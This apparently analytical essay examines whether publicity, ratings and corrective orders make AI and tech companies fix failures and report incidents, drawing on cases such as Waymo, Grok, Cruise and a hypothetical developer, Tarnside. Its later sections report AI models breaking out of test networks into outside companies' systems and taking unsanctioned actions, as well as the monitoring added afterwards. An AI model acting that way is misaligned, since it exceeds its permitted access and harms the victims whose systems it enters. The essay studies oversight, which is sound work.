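A company can be under orders from several authorities at once, and each authority may know little about the others' orders. In 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau tried to solve this problem with a rule that required lenders and other nonbank financial companies to register when an agency or court had issued an order against them for breaking consumer protection law. Larger companies would have had to name an executive to report every year on whether they were complying with the orders. The bureau planned to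 publish the register so that regulators and customers could spot repeat offenders.

Under new leadership, the bureau announced in 2025 that it would not prioritise enforcing the registration deadlines, then repealed the rule, saying its benefits did not justify the costs. The register did not last long enough to show whether it would have reduced repeat violations.

Orders can also be vulnerable to a change of policy. In September 2026 a judge refused to approve a settlement between the FTC and TikTok that would have cancelled an earlier consent decree, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026).

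A register of orders against AI developers could be useful even without much publicity. Tarnside might be under orders in South Korea and the EU for the same underlying fault. Officials in both places could see this at once from a shared register, and researchers could use it to count repeat failures, provided that each entry recorded the cause as well as the rule broken.

### Companies under orders were worse to begin with

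Even a perfect register would not show by itself whether orders work, because authorities issue orders to companies that have already failed. Suppose careless companies have a 40 per cent chance of a repeat failure each year and careful ones have a 10 per cent chance. An authority puts all the careless companies under orders, which cut their risk to 25 per cent. The orders have prevented more than a third of the repeat failures expected among those companies. But companies under orders still fail two and a half times as often as the rest, so someone comparing the two groups may conclude that orders are useless or even harmful.

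Comparing a company's record before and after an order overstates the order's effect, because authorities tend to issue orders after an unusually bad year, and incidents would probably have fallen the next year anyway.

The rule for closing a case can mislead in the same way. Levine described the problem in a federal programme that recognises unusually safe workplaces. Its members have far fewer injuries than others in their industries, but workplaces must have a low injury rate to join and stay in. If an AI authority closed cases only after six months without an incident, companies with closed cases would look safer than the rest, even if some had just been lucky.

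Lotteries solved this problem for workplace inspections, but there are too few frontier developers to divide into two groups. An authority could instead randomize within a company. For example, Tarnside could introduce its new network check in a randomly chosen half of its test networks first, keeping tests in the other half on hold. If the outside engineer then found open connections in 2 per cent of the first half and 9 per cent of the second, the check would be the most likely reason. An authority could use this method to learn whether one repair worked at one company, which is a narrower question than whether orders work.

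### Which repairs last

Mendeloff and colleagues found that how often employers repeated a violation depended on the kind of repair required. Employers were least likely to repeat violations of rules that required a written plan. They repeated violations of cleaning and maintenance rules much more often, in some types of inspection about twice as often as violations of training rules. An employer only has to write a plan once but has to clean the floor every day. The orders that companies find easiest to keep obeying may therefore do the least for safety.

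Difficult repairs were also less durable. When OSHA allowed twice as long to fix a hazard, the repeat rate was about 5 to 10 per cent higher. An authority might reasonably plan more follow-up visits for the repairs that take longest.

A repair is also more likely to last if an inspector can see when it has failed. In an older study that Mendeloff and colleagues cite, inspectors estimated how often a visit the day before an accident would have revealed the violation involved. Their estimate was more than 80 per cent for missing machine guards and between 20 and 50 per cent for most other violations. An open connection in a test network is easy to detect, like a missing guard. Facebook's sharing of data behind a privacy page that looked reassuring was much harder to detect.

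The most important difference may be whether the company profits from the violation. Twitter used the phone numbers to sell advertisements, and the FTC alleged that Facebook often decided whether to enforce its rules on app developers based on its own financial interest. Tarnside earns nothing from an open test network, so closing it would require little more than money and attention. An order to hold back a profitable model until its behaviour improved would be more like the orders against Facebook, and the authority would need frequent independent tests and a penalty it could impose within months.

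## What AI developers did when they were named or ordered to change

Governments have seldom publicly named AI developers as a formal sanction, even in Japan, where the law may allow it. Most of the evidence on how developers respond to publicity comes from cases where researchers and campaigners published test results or grades. The evidence on orders comes from a few well-known cases.

### The audit of face-analysis software

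An early example is *Gender Shades*, a study of software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is male or female. In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii on photographs of members of parliament, with roughly equal numbers of men and women and of lighter and darker faces. The software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the results to the companies privately in December 2017, told them when the study would come out, and named them publicly in February 2018.

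*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test that August. All three companies had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first study had not covered. Amazon's software misclassified 31.37 per cent of darker-skinned women, and software from Kairos, a smaller company, misclassified 22.50 per cent.

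The named companies improved most where the first study had found the worst errors, which suggests they were responding to it. But the comparison with Amazon and Kairos can't show how much of the improvement came from naming, because nobody had run the test on their software in 2017. If Kairos had misclassified 42 per cent of darker-skinned women that year, it would have improved by more than IBM without being named. Kairos had also responded publicly to the first study, so the publicity had affected it too.

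The three named companies improved by different amounts. At Microsoft, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates fell from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5. At IBM it fell from 34.4 to 16.7, and IBM's software still misclassified about one in six darker-skinned women.

IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190. Buolamwini presented IBM's updated results alongside the original study, so the company must have started work while the findings were still private. As with Slovenia's tax debtors, the prospect of being named may have had as much effect as the naming. The researchers had also privately told the companies what was wrong, which could have led to some improvement even if they had never planned to publish.

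Finding out what had changed required a test that outsiders could repeat. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, whereas Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97 per cent. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99 per cent. The researchers had also withheld their set of photographs from the companies, which made it harder to improve test results without improving the product, although the published study contained enough detail for someone to rebuild the set.

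Even a good test of one task can miss problems in another. In 2019 a US government laboratory examined 189 face-recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. It found that false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Attempts to fix bias could also cause new problems. IBM built a more diverse dataset from Flickr photographs of people who had not agreed to appear in it.

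Anybody with a developer's account could test the face-analysis products, but outsiders can't enter Tarnside's test networks.

### Transparency scores that rose and then fell

In 2023, a Stanford-led team started the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on how much they disclose about 100 topics, such as their training data and how people use their models. The average score rose from 37 that year to 58 in 2024, and all eight companies that the team scored in both years improved.

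Much of that rise came from the scoring process. The first edition relied on public information, but for the second the team asked companies to submit reports. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, 2025) reports that each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 topics. This is good evidence that a rating body can get companies to reveal more by asking them, though the topics concerned transparency rather than safety.

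The gains did not last. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the average score had fallen to about 41. Meta's score fell by 29 points, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14. Part of the fall came from a harder test, because the researchers had changed the topics and raised their standards, whereas in Los Angeles easier grading had explained part of the rise in hygiene scores. But companies also stopped disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

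Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74 per cent of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024, but only 30 per cent did in 2025. When a company refuses, a private rating body can do little except compile the information itself.

Of the six companies that appeared in all three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, AI21 Labs rose from 25 points to 66, while Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places to the bottom two. Supporters of ratings could cite AI21 Labs as a company that responded to a poor score, though some of these changes may have occurred only because extreme scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

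The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. If so, a rating might stop Tarnside from being the worst developer but not make it a good one. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which fits the argument that business customers put more pressure on developers than consumers do.

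The index may have had a more lasting effect through legislation. Wan and colleagues report that the EU drew on the first edition for the AI Act's transparency requirements. Bui thought the American pollution register had worked similarly, by giving governments the information to write stricter rules.

### Safety grades and weaker pledges

The Future of Life Institute began grading companies on safety in 2024. "The purpose of this is not to shame anybody," its president, Max Tegmark, told IEEE Spectrum, as a forum post headed *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024* records. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave "reputational pressure to meet higher standards" as an aim. These are the overall grades in three of its editions:

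| Company | 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D+ or lower | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D− | D− |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F |

Companies with low grades have generally not improved them. Of the five companies with a D or D− in December 2025, only Meta had a higher grade by July 2026. Alibaba's grade was unchanged, and the other three companies' grades had fallen. Small changes mean little because each grade averages the opinions of a few experts, who each decide how to weigh the evidence.

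Meta's rise may have come from preparing for new laws rather than for its next grade. The Future of Life Institute credits the company with a more detailed safety framework, a document that sets out how a developer will identify and reduce severe risks. But it notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated such frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU.

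The four highest-graded companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had each pledged to pause development unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. By July 2026 all four had weakened or dropped these pledges, which were among their most important, and some had made them depend on what competitors did. The reviewers criticised this as moving the goalposts, yet Anthropic kept its C+ and the highest rank.

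A company that cares about its grade could still abandon a pledge to pause. Suppose a three-month pause would cost Tarnside $500 million in sales, while a lower grade would cost it one $50 million contract. Its managers would have a financial reason to break the pledge. An overall grade also lets a company offset a broken promise by doing well on other indicators, much as a restaurant in Los Angeles could keep its A despite a serious fault.

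Tegmark thinks the index does influence companies. He told Axios that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and pointed out that more than half of the companies now answer it. But answering a survey takes little effort. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the four lowest-scoring companies, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not respond. Either they had little to report or their silence lowered their grades. In both cases, the rating had the least influence on the companies that scored lowest.

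A company can also reject the standard it is graded against. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers of open-weight models, which customers can download, adapt and fit with their own safety controls. Axios also reports that the institute has long campaigned for stronger action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. A low-rated company can easily cite these views to dismiss its grades, though they don't make the grades wrong.

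The reviewers mostly judged policies, published research and company disclosures, with a cut-off of 3 June 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic got the two highest scores in July and disclosed break-ins by their models later that month. Policies and disclosures would have revealed little about whether a company's test networks were sealed.

Measuring how models behave could avoid part of this problem. If a rating body kept some of its tests private and repeated them on later models, it could provide the kind of evidence that Raji and Buolamwini had, with a starting figure for every company.

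### An accusation with no public verdict

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, a California law that had taken effect the month before. The law requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI's framework called for safeguards at that level to prevent a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without them.

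OpenAI denied this, saying the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests and experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure that ability. A lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

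California's attorney general can seek penalties that could reach millions of dollars, but his office would not confirm or deny an investigation. No ruling or penalty seems to have become public since. OpenAI therefore has neither an order to obey nor a finding that clears it, and its customers can't tell which side was right. If the attorney general had settled what the framework means, other developers could have learned from the case too.

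The case also shows how a law that enforces companies' own promises can discourage ambitious ones. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law's minimum as little more than adopting a plan of the company's choice and being honest about it. If Tarnside promises that two people will check every test network, the authority can punish it for having only one person do it, but it has much less to enforce if the company promises only "appropriate checks". Frontier developers also had competitive reasons to weaken their pledges, so the law may not have caused any of the changes that the index recorded.

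### Italy's order on ChatGPT

In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. A bug had recently exposed the titles of some ChatGPT users' conversations to other users. The authority also said that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training its models on that data, and did not check users' ages. In response, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

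In April the authority set out its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, about four weeks after withdrawing it. By then it had explained more clearly how it used personal data, created a form for people to object to the use of their data in training, and begun asking Italian users to confirm their age.

The order probably worked quickly because OpenAI could not offer its service in Italy until it complied. The changes were also cheap, and officials could check them by opening the website. They were less effective on harder problems: a twelve-year-old could still claim to be eighteen, and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training did not settle whether the training had been lawful.

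Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. It cited the lack of a legal basis for using personal data to train ChatGPT, inadequate age checks and OpenAI's failure to notify it of the 2023 data breach. It also ordered the company to run a six-month campaign in the Italian media explaining how ChatGPT uses personal data. OpenAI called the decision disproportionate and appealed. A court in Rome suspended the fine in 2025 and annulled it in 2026.

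OpenAI changed its service within weeks of the order, whereas the fine came 21 months later and was overturned on appeal. The case is less informative about repeat failures, because the authority was punishing OpenAI's earlier conduct rather than a new breach, and OpenAI had fixed the bug before the order. The case also did not lead every other developer to prepare for the same questions, since the authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025 over how the company handled personal data.

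### Waymo and the school buses

The best record of whether an AI failure recurred after a repair concerns Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. American drivers must usually stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly drove past such buses. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October after a case in Atlanta.

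NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the cause. The company had programmed its cars not to obstruct buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other vehicles would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. Waymo's engineers found the problem in October, and the company repaired all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

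The school district in Austin, Texas, wanted Waymo to stop operating while children got on and off buses. NHTSA then asked the company whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo announced a voluntary recall on 5 December but declined to suspend the service, saying its software changes were sufficient. Regulators can be much tougher with robotaxis. In 2023, California suspended the permits of Waymo's rival Cruise.

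Waymo had already finished the repair when it filed the recall, so the recall changed nothing in the cars. It did put the company's diagnosis on record and give NHTSA something to check. It is hard to tell what prompted the repair, because Waymo noticed the rising number of cases through its own monitoring in the same month that NHTSA opened its investigation.

Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses. School Transportation News reported that the Austin school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, up from 19 when it wrote to Waymo. The district gathered these figures independently of Waymo, using cameras on its buses that film vehicles passing the stop arm.

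One of the new cases had a different immediate cause, which was a remote assistant's answer. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes what happened in Austin on 12 January. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

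As with Anthropic's break-ins, whether the January case was a repeat failure depends on the diagnosis of the original one. If the original cause was software that gave too much weight to keeping out of the way, Waymo may have fixed it, and the January case was a new failure. If the cause was that Waymo had no reliable way to keep a car stationary until the bus had finished, the first repair covered only part of the problem. A thorough root cause analysis would have included other reasons a stopped car might move off, such as a wrong answer from a person.

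In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether Waymo's repair was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the repair was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

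Both statements could be true even if the repair helped. Suppose there were 10 incidents in the two months before Waymo finished the repair and 15 in the ten months after it. Most would have happened after the repair, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 5 to 1.5. Outsiders can't calculate the real rates because NHTSA has kept the total confidential. To judge whether the repair helped, they would also need to know how many school buses the cars met in each period.

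Waymo was more cautious with a later fault. In a 2026 recall of cars that could enter closed construction zones on freeways, it restricted freeway driving while it developed a repair, according to NHTSA. The restriction protected other road users even if the diagnosis was wrong. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles twice in November, once because some had entered closed freeway lanes and once because they did not stay stopped for police hand signals. The closed-lane fault may be another case of a problem returning, or a similar failure with a different cause.

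### Grok and several kinds of pressure at once

Waymo faced bad publicity and a federal investigation at the same time, and the pressures overlapped even more for xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. From late December 2025, users of X asked Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis or almost naked. Grok posted the results publicly, and some showed children.

The reaction came within about two weeks. News organisations around the world covered the images, Indian officials demanded that X act, and the European Commission told the company to keep its internal documents about Grok. On 9 January, X restricted image generation on the platform to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Two days later, California's attorney general also announced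 an investigation. X then said it would stop Grok on the platform from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

The order of events does little to separate the effects of publicity from those of enforcement. The first restriction came before the national blocks, so they can't have caused it, but the company may have seen that governments were considering action. The second, stronger restriction followed the blocks, two investigations and several more days of criticism. Each official step also produced more news coverage, so enforcement caused some of the publicity.

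Comparing countries would not help much, because X said the second restriction applied to all users, which left no similar group unaffected. xAI's internal messages from those two weeks would be better evidence, because they might show what worried its managers when they made each decision.

The restrictions were also incomplete. When Reuters journalists tested the Grok chatbot after the announcement, it still produced sexualised images for most of their requests, even when they said that the person in the photograph had not consented. X had restricted what Grok posted in public more than what it would make in private. Power companies had similarly made their published emissions look better while their exempt plants became dirtier. Malaysia and Indonesia lifted their blocks within a few weeks, after the company told them about its new safeguards. They could have better judged whether those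 safeguards worked by having them independently tested before restoring access.

### The cases compared

| Case | Tool | Demand | Change made | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face analysis | Private warning, then named test results | None formally | New versions with far fewer errors on darker-skinned women | Some errors remained, especially at IBM |
| Transparency index | Public scores | Disclose more | Companies revealed new information in 2024 | Several disclosed less in 2025 |
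| Safety index | Public grades | Improve safety practices | Meta's grade rose, perhaps because of new laws | Four leading companies weakened pledges |
| OpenAI in California | Public accusation by a watchdog | Follow its own safety framework | None known | Unknown, since no authority has ruled on the first case |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Binding order, then a fine | Inform users, allow objections, check ages | New notices, an objection form and an age question within weeks | Unclear; the fine concerned earlier conduct |
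| Waymo and school buses | Investigation and voluntary recall | Stay stopped for school buses | New software in every affected car | Cars passed more buses, at least once for a different immediate reason |
| Grok's images | Publicity, official requests and national blocks | Stop sexualised images of real people | Limits on image editing | Journalists still obtained such images |

The rows don't allow a fair comparison between publicity and orders. Officials were most involved in the Waymo and Grok cases, and they got involved partly because the failures were visible on the street or on a social network. Waymo's later failures are also the most thoroughly recorded, so its problems may only seem to have recurred more than those in cases that nobody checked.

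Independent measurement seems to have mattered under both tools. Researchers used their own photographs to discover that IBM's repair was less complete than IBM had reported, and Austin used its own cameras to dispute Waymo's confidence in its software. An authority that wanted to know whether Tarnside's networks had stayed sealed would have to rely on Tarnside to report the next break-in, unless an order required independent monitoring.

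## How each tool affects the reporting of incidents

Companies often discover failures through their own testing before an authority does, and whether they report them depends partly on how they expect the authority to respond. A company that reports a failure can expect some damage to its reputation if the authority tends to publish names, or having to fix the failure if the authority tends to issue corrective orders.

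*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that offenders will confess if the fine for confessing is slightly lower than the fine they can expect, on average, if they stay silent. Suppose a company that stays silent has a 20 per cent chance of a $10 million fine, an expected cost of $2 million. If the fine for confessing is slightly less than $2 million, the company will confess. Breaking the law still costs it almost as much as before, and the authority no longer has to spend money on catching it.

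Innes (1999), in *Remediation and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, adds that self-reporting gets more damage repaired. A company that reports a chemical spill can start cleaning it up at once, whereas a company that hides the spill may clean it up only if somebody finds it.

### When hiding an incident is cheaper

A simple formula combines these ideas. A company that cares only about money will report an incident if

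C + R ≤ p × (C + H + F)

C is the cost of the repair that the authority orders, and R is the company's reputational loss after a report. If the company hides the incident, somebody exposes it with probability p. The company then still has to make the repair, and it also pays a fine F and suffers a loss H from the exposure. The formula assumes that the company makes the repair only if the authority learns of the incident.

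Suppose Tarnside's repair costs $2 million and a public report would cost it $10 million in lost business. Exposure would cost it $20 million and a $1 million fine, and the chance of exposure is 20 per cent. Tarnside's choice then depends on the authority's policy and the cost of the repair (in millions of dollars):

| Situation | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Tarnside's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
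| The authority names companies that report | 2 + 10 = 12 | 0.2 × (2 + 20 + 1) = 4.6 | Hide |
| The authority keeps reports confidential | 2 | 4.6 | Report |
| Reports are confidential, but the repair costs 30 | 30 | 0.2 × (30 + 20 + 1) = 10.2 | Hide |
| The authority names companies that report, but condemns concealment so strongly that exposure costs 60 | 2 + 10 = 12 | 0.2 × (2 + 60 + 1) = 12.6 | Report |

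Corrective orders can also discourage reporting, because confidentiality is enough to make a company report a fault that is cheap to fix, but not an expensive one. With these figures, Tarnside would not report any fault that cost more than $5.25 million to fix. If the most serious faults are also the most expensive to fix, the authority will hear only about the smaller ones.

To get Tarnside to report an incident that requires a $30 million repair, the authority would have to raise the chance of exposure to about 59 per cent or the fine to $100 million. Letting Tarnside propose a cheaper repair that passes the same test might be easier.

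Publicity can encourage reporting if the authority saves its strongest condemnation for companies that hide incidents. The incentive to report depends on how much more a company loses if it is caught hiding an incident than if it reports it.

Confidentiality also gives Tarnside less reason to prevent incidents, because its expected cost per incident falls from $4.6 million to $2 million when the authority stops naming companies that report. The authority could follow Kaplow and Shavell and charge Tarnside up to $2.6 million for a confidential report without making silence cheaper than reporting.

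The formula leaves out one important possibility, which is that a company might avoid finding incidents in the first place.

### Pilots who report to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

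The FAA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System the following year but soon handed it to NASA, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. Wei and Heim explain that NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, removes identifying details from the reports and that the FAA generally can't use them for enforcement. Even if the FAA learns of a violation some other way, pilots who reported it within ten days usually escape a penalty, unless the violation was deliberate or involved a crime or an accident.

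In the formula, R is close to zero and a report protects the pilot against F. C is also close to zero for the pilot, who doesn't pay to redraw a confusing chart. People report a lot, as the formula predicts. NASA has received more than two million reports, some of which revealed hazards that no other source had. This doesn't show how many accidents the system prevented, because no similar group of pilots went without it.

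The American railway regulator copied the system and asked NASA to run it, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Confidentiality alone is therefore not enough. A pilot can send NASA a report without asking anybody, whereas a railway worker can use the rail system only if the employer has joined. A reporting system for frontier developers would be more like the railway one if each company had to decide whether to take part.

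Wei and Heim have other reasons to doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI. AI developers compete over technical details that a useful report might reveal. The FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes with trade unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry.

### Factories that report to the EPA

The EPA's Audit Policy is a better test of whether companies will report a problem they then have to fix. Since 1995 the agency has waived or greatly reduced fines for companies that find their own violations, disclose them promptly, correct them (usually within 60 days) and take steps to prevent a recurrence. The agency can still recover any money the companies saved by breaking the law. The policy therefore reduces F for companies that report, but they still pay C.

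*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) studied which facilities used the policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them. They were also more likely to do so if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Both results fit the formula, because an inspection makes exposure seem more likely and immunity reduces the penalty for confessing.

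*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), a later study by the same researchers, found that facilities that disclosed violations went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also inspected them less often afterwards, which further rewarded reporting. But disclosure was voluntary, and the facilities that disclosed may have been planning to improve anyway. Many of the violations that companies disclosed under the policy also consisted of missing paperwork, which is cheap to correct. The policy's record is therefore good evidence for the $2 million repair in Tarnside's case but weak evidence for the $30 million one.

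In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel examined whether facilities kept their promises to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to do so when regulators watched them closely, and less likely when they had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record. Likewise, a developer that promises to monitor its own tests after a scandal might need more checking than one that promised before any scandal.

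The Audit Policy generally denies leniency for a violation that repeats a similar one at the same facility within three years. This gives companies more reason to hide repeat failures, even though it seems reasonable to deny leniency to those that didn't learn the first time. Repeat failures are what an authority most needs to know about if it wants to learn whether its orders work.

### What Cruise left out

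A company can also report an incident and omit the worst part. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA described the collision but not the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise later hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met regulators the day after the crash. At those meetings, staff played a video of the crash, or tried to over a poor connection, but did not point out the dragging.

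California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators rather than a plan to deceive them. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to pay $500,000.

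The crash happened on a city street, so Cruise could not have hidden it, and its managers had to decide how much to disclose. They were already worried about press coverage that blamed their car for the first impact, and disclosing that the car had dragged the pedestrian would have further damaged the company's reputation. Hiding the dragging turned out to be far more expensive, mostly because of the suspension. The two federal penalties for the incomplete reports totaled only $2 million.

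One of those penalties, for $1.5 million, was part of a September 2024 consent order with NHTSA that dealt with the reporting failure itself. Cruise had to submit a plan for reporting crashes properly and give the agency extra information about its operations for at least two years. Less than three months later, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, so the order never had a fair test. It still shows how an authority can order a company to fix its reporting as well as the fault that caused the accident.

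### Who told whom in July 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' break-ins without a clear legal duty to tell the public. The first victim to come forward was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found further incidents in its own tests. The accounts by OpenAI (2026), Anthropic and AISI, together with OpenAI (2026) on the outside tests, give this sequence:

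| Date | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent broke into its systems, without knowing which model was responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies its contractor, Irregular, and contacts three organisations that its models had broken into |
| 28 July | OpenAI adds that its models used a small number of accounts on other companies' services |
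| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI about a separate break-in during its tests |
| 30 July | Anthropic announces its three incidents |
| 3 August | AISI tells OpenAI what it found |
| 4 August | AISI and OpenAI publish accounts of the further incidents |

Of the two companies' first disclosures, OpenAI's is less surprising, because Hugging Face had already published its own account and, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, had contacted the FBI. A company in OpenAI's position had to expect that investigators might trace the attack. If Tarnside had a 60 per cent chance of exposure, hiding the incident would cost it $13.8 million, compared with $12 million for a public report.

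Anthropic's disclosure is harder to explain with the formula. The two victims it reached had noticed nothing, and when its staff found the incidents on 24 July, it could have kept them secret. It may have wanted to do the right thing, and it may also have thought that exposure was becoming more likely, since other companies were now searching their records and Irregular worked for several of them. Disclosing after OpenAI was probably also less damaging. Anthropic's announcement listed several differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, including that Anthropic had found its incidents through its own review.

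Telling the victims can matter more than telling the public, because an organisation that doesn't know about a break-in can't change its stolen passwords. Anthropic contacted its three victims three days before the announcement, although one had not yet responded. An authority that doesn't publicly name a company should still require the company to warn the victims.

### Were the companies that disclosed punished for it?

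After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, critics quickly demanded a fuller account. Forlini (2026) reported their demands in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* three days after the announcement. The critics included Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. OpenAI published more details the following week and said that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, would assess its models' behaviour.

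*The Courtesy Regime*, an essay from August 2026, argues that companies learn to keep quiet when they get bad press for admitting incidents, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did. According to the essay, another developer got no bad press, even though its models were responsible for most of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI had found. OpenAI had referred to that developer only as "another lab".

The example is wrong, because AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) names the other developer, which was one of the two that had already come forward. The report attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) also named both companies that day.

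Google is a better example for the essay's argument. Irregular says it warned four companies in late July, and Google was the last of them to disclose a breach. It avoided the first weeks of coverage, and such incidents were no longer new by the time it spoke. A communications adviser could reasonably conclude that waiting is the better strategy.

OpenAI's announcement led to other disclosures. Anthropic says the announcement prompted it to begin its own search, and it urged other developers to search too. The search led Anthropic to contact Irregular, which told OpenAI two days later about a break-in that OpenAI had not announced. The announcement therefore probably helped OpenAI learn about another failure involving its own models.

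Both accounts can be true. One company's disclosure can lead others to search their records and make them less afraid of admitting what they find, while still leaving the first company worse off than those that wait. The July events are also weak evidence about publicity as a sanction, because no authority named OpenAI. Its announcement may have led others to act because it showed them what to look for. An anonymous technical warning might have done the same, though it would probably have put less pressure on them.

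*The Courtesy Regime* also considers the suspicion that these disclosures were advertisements. A model that breaks into a well-defended company shows that it is capable, so R could be negative for some incidents. Companies would then volunteer impressive failures and keep quiet about embarrassing ones, such as a leak caused by a careless employee. Anthropic's account is evidence against the strongest version of this suspicion, since it describes basic techniques, weak passwords and a mistake in setting up a test.

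### Old incidents and new repairs

Many of the incidents that companies disclosed after July had happened before those companies changed their testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes the changes the company made over the previous month. Anthropic introduced software that can stop a test when a model unexpectedly gets online, and asked outside testers to check every network before use, give models explicit limits and monitor tests as they run.

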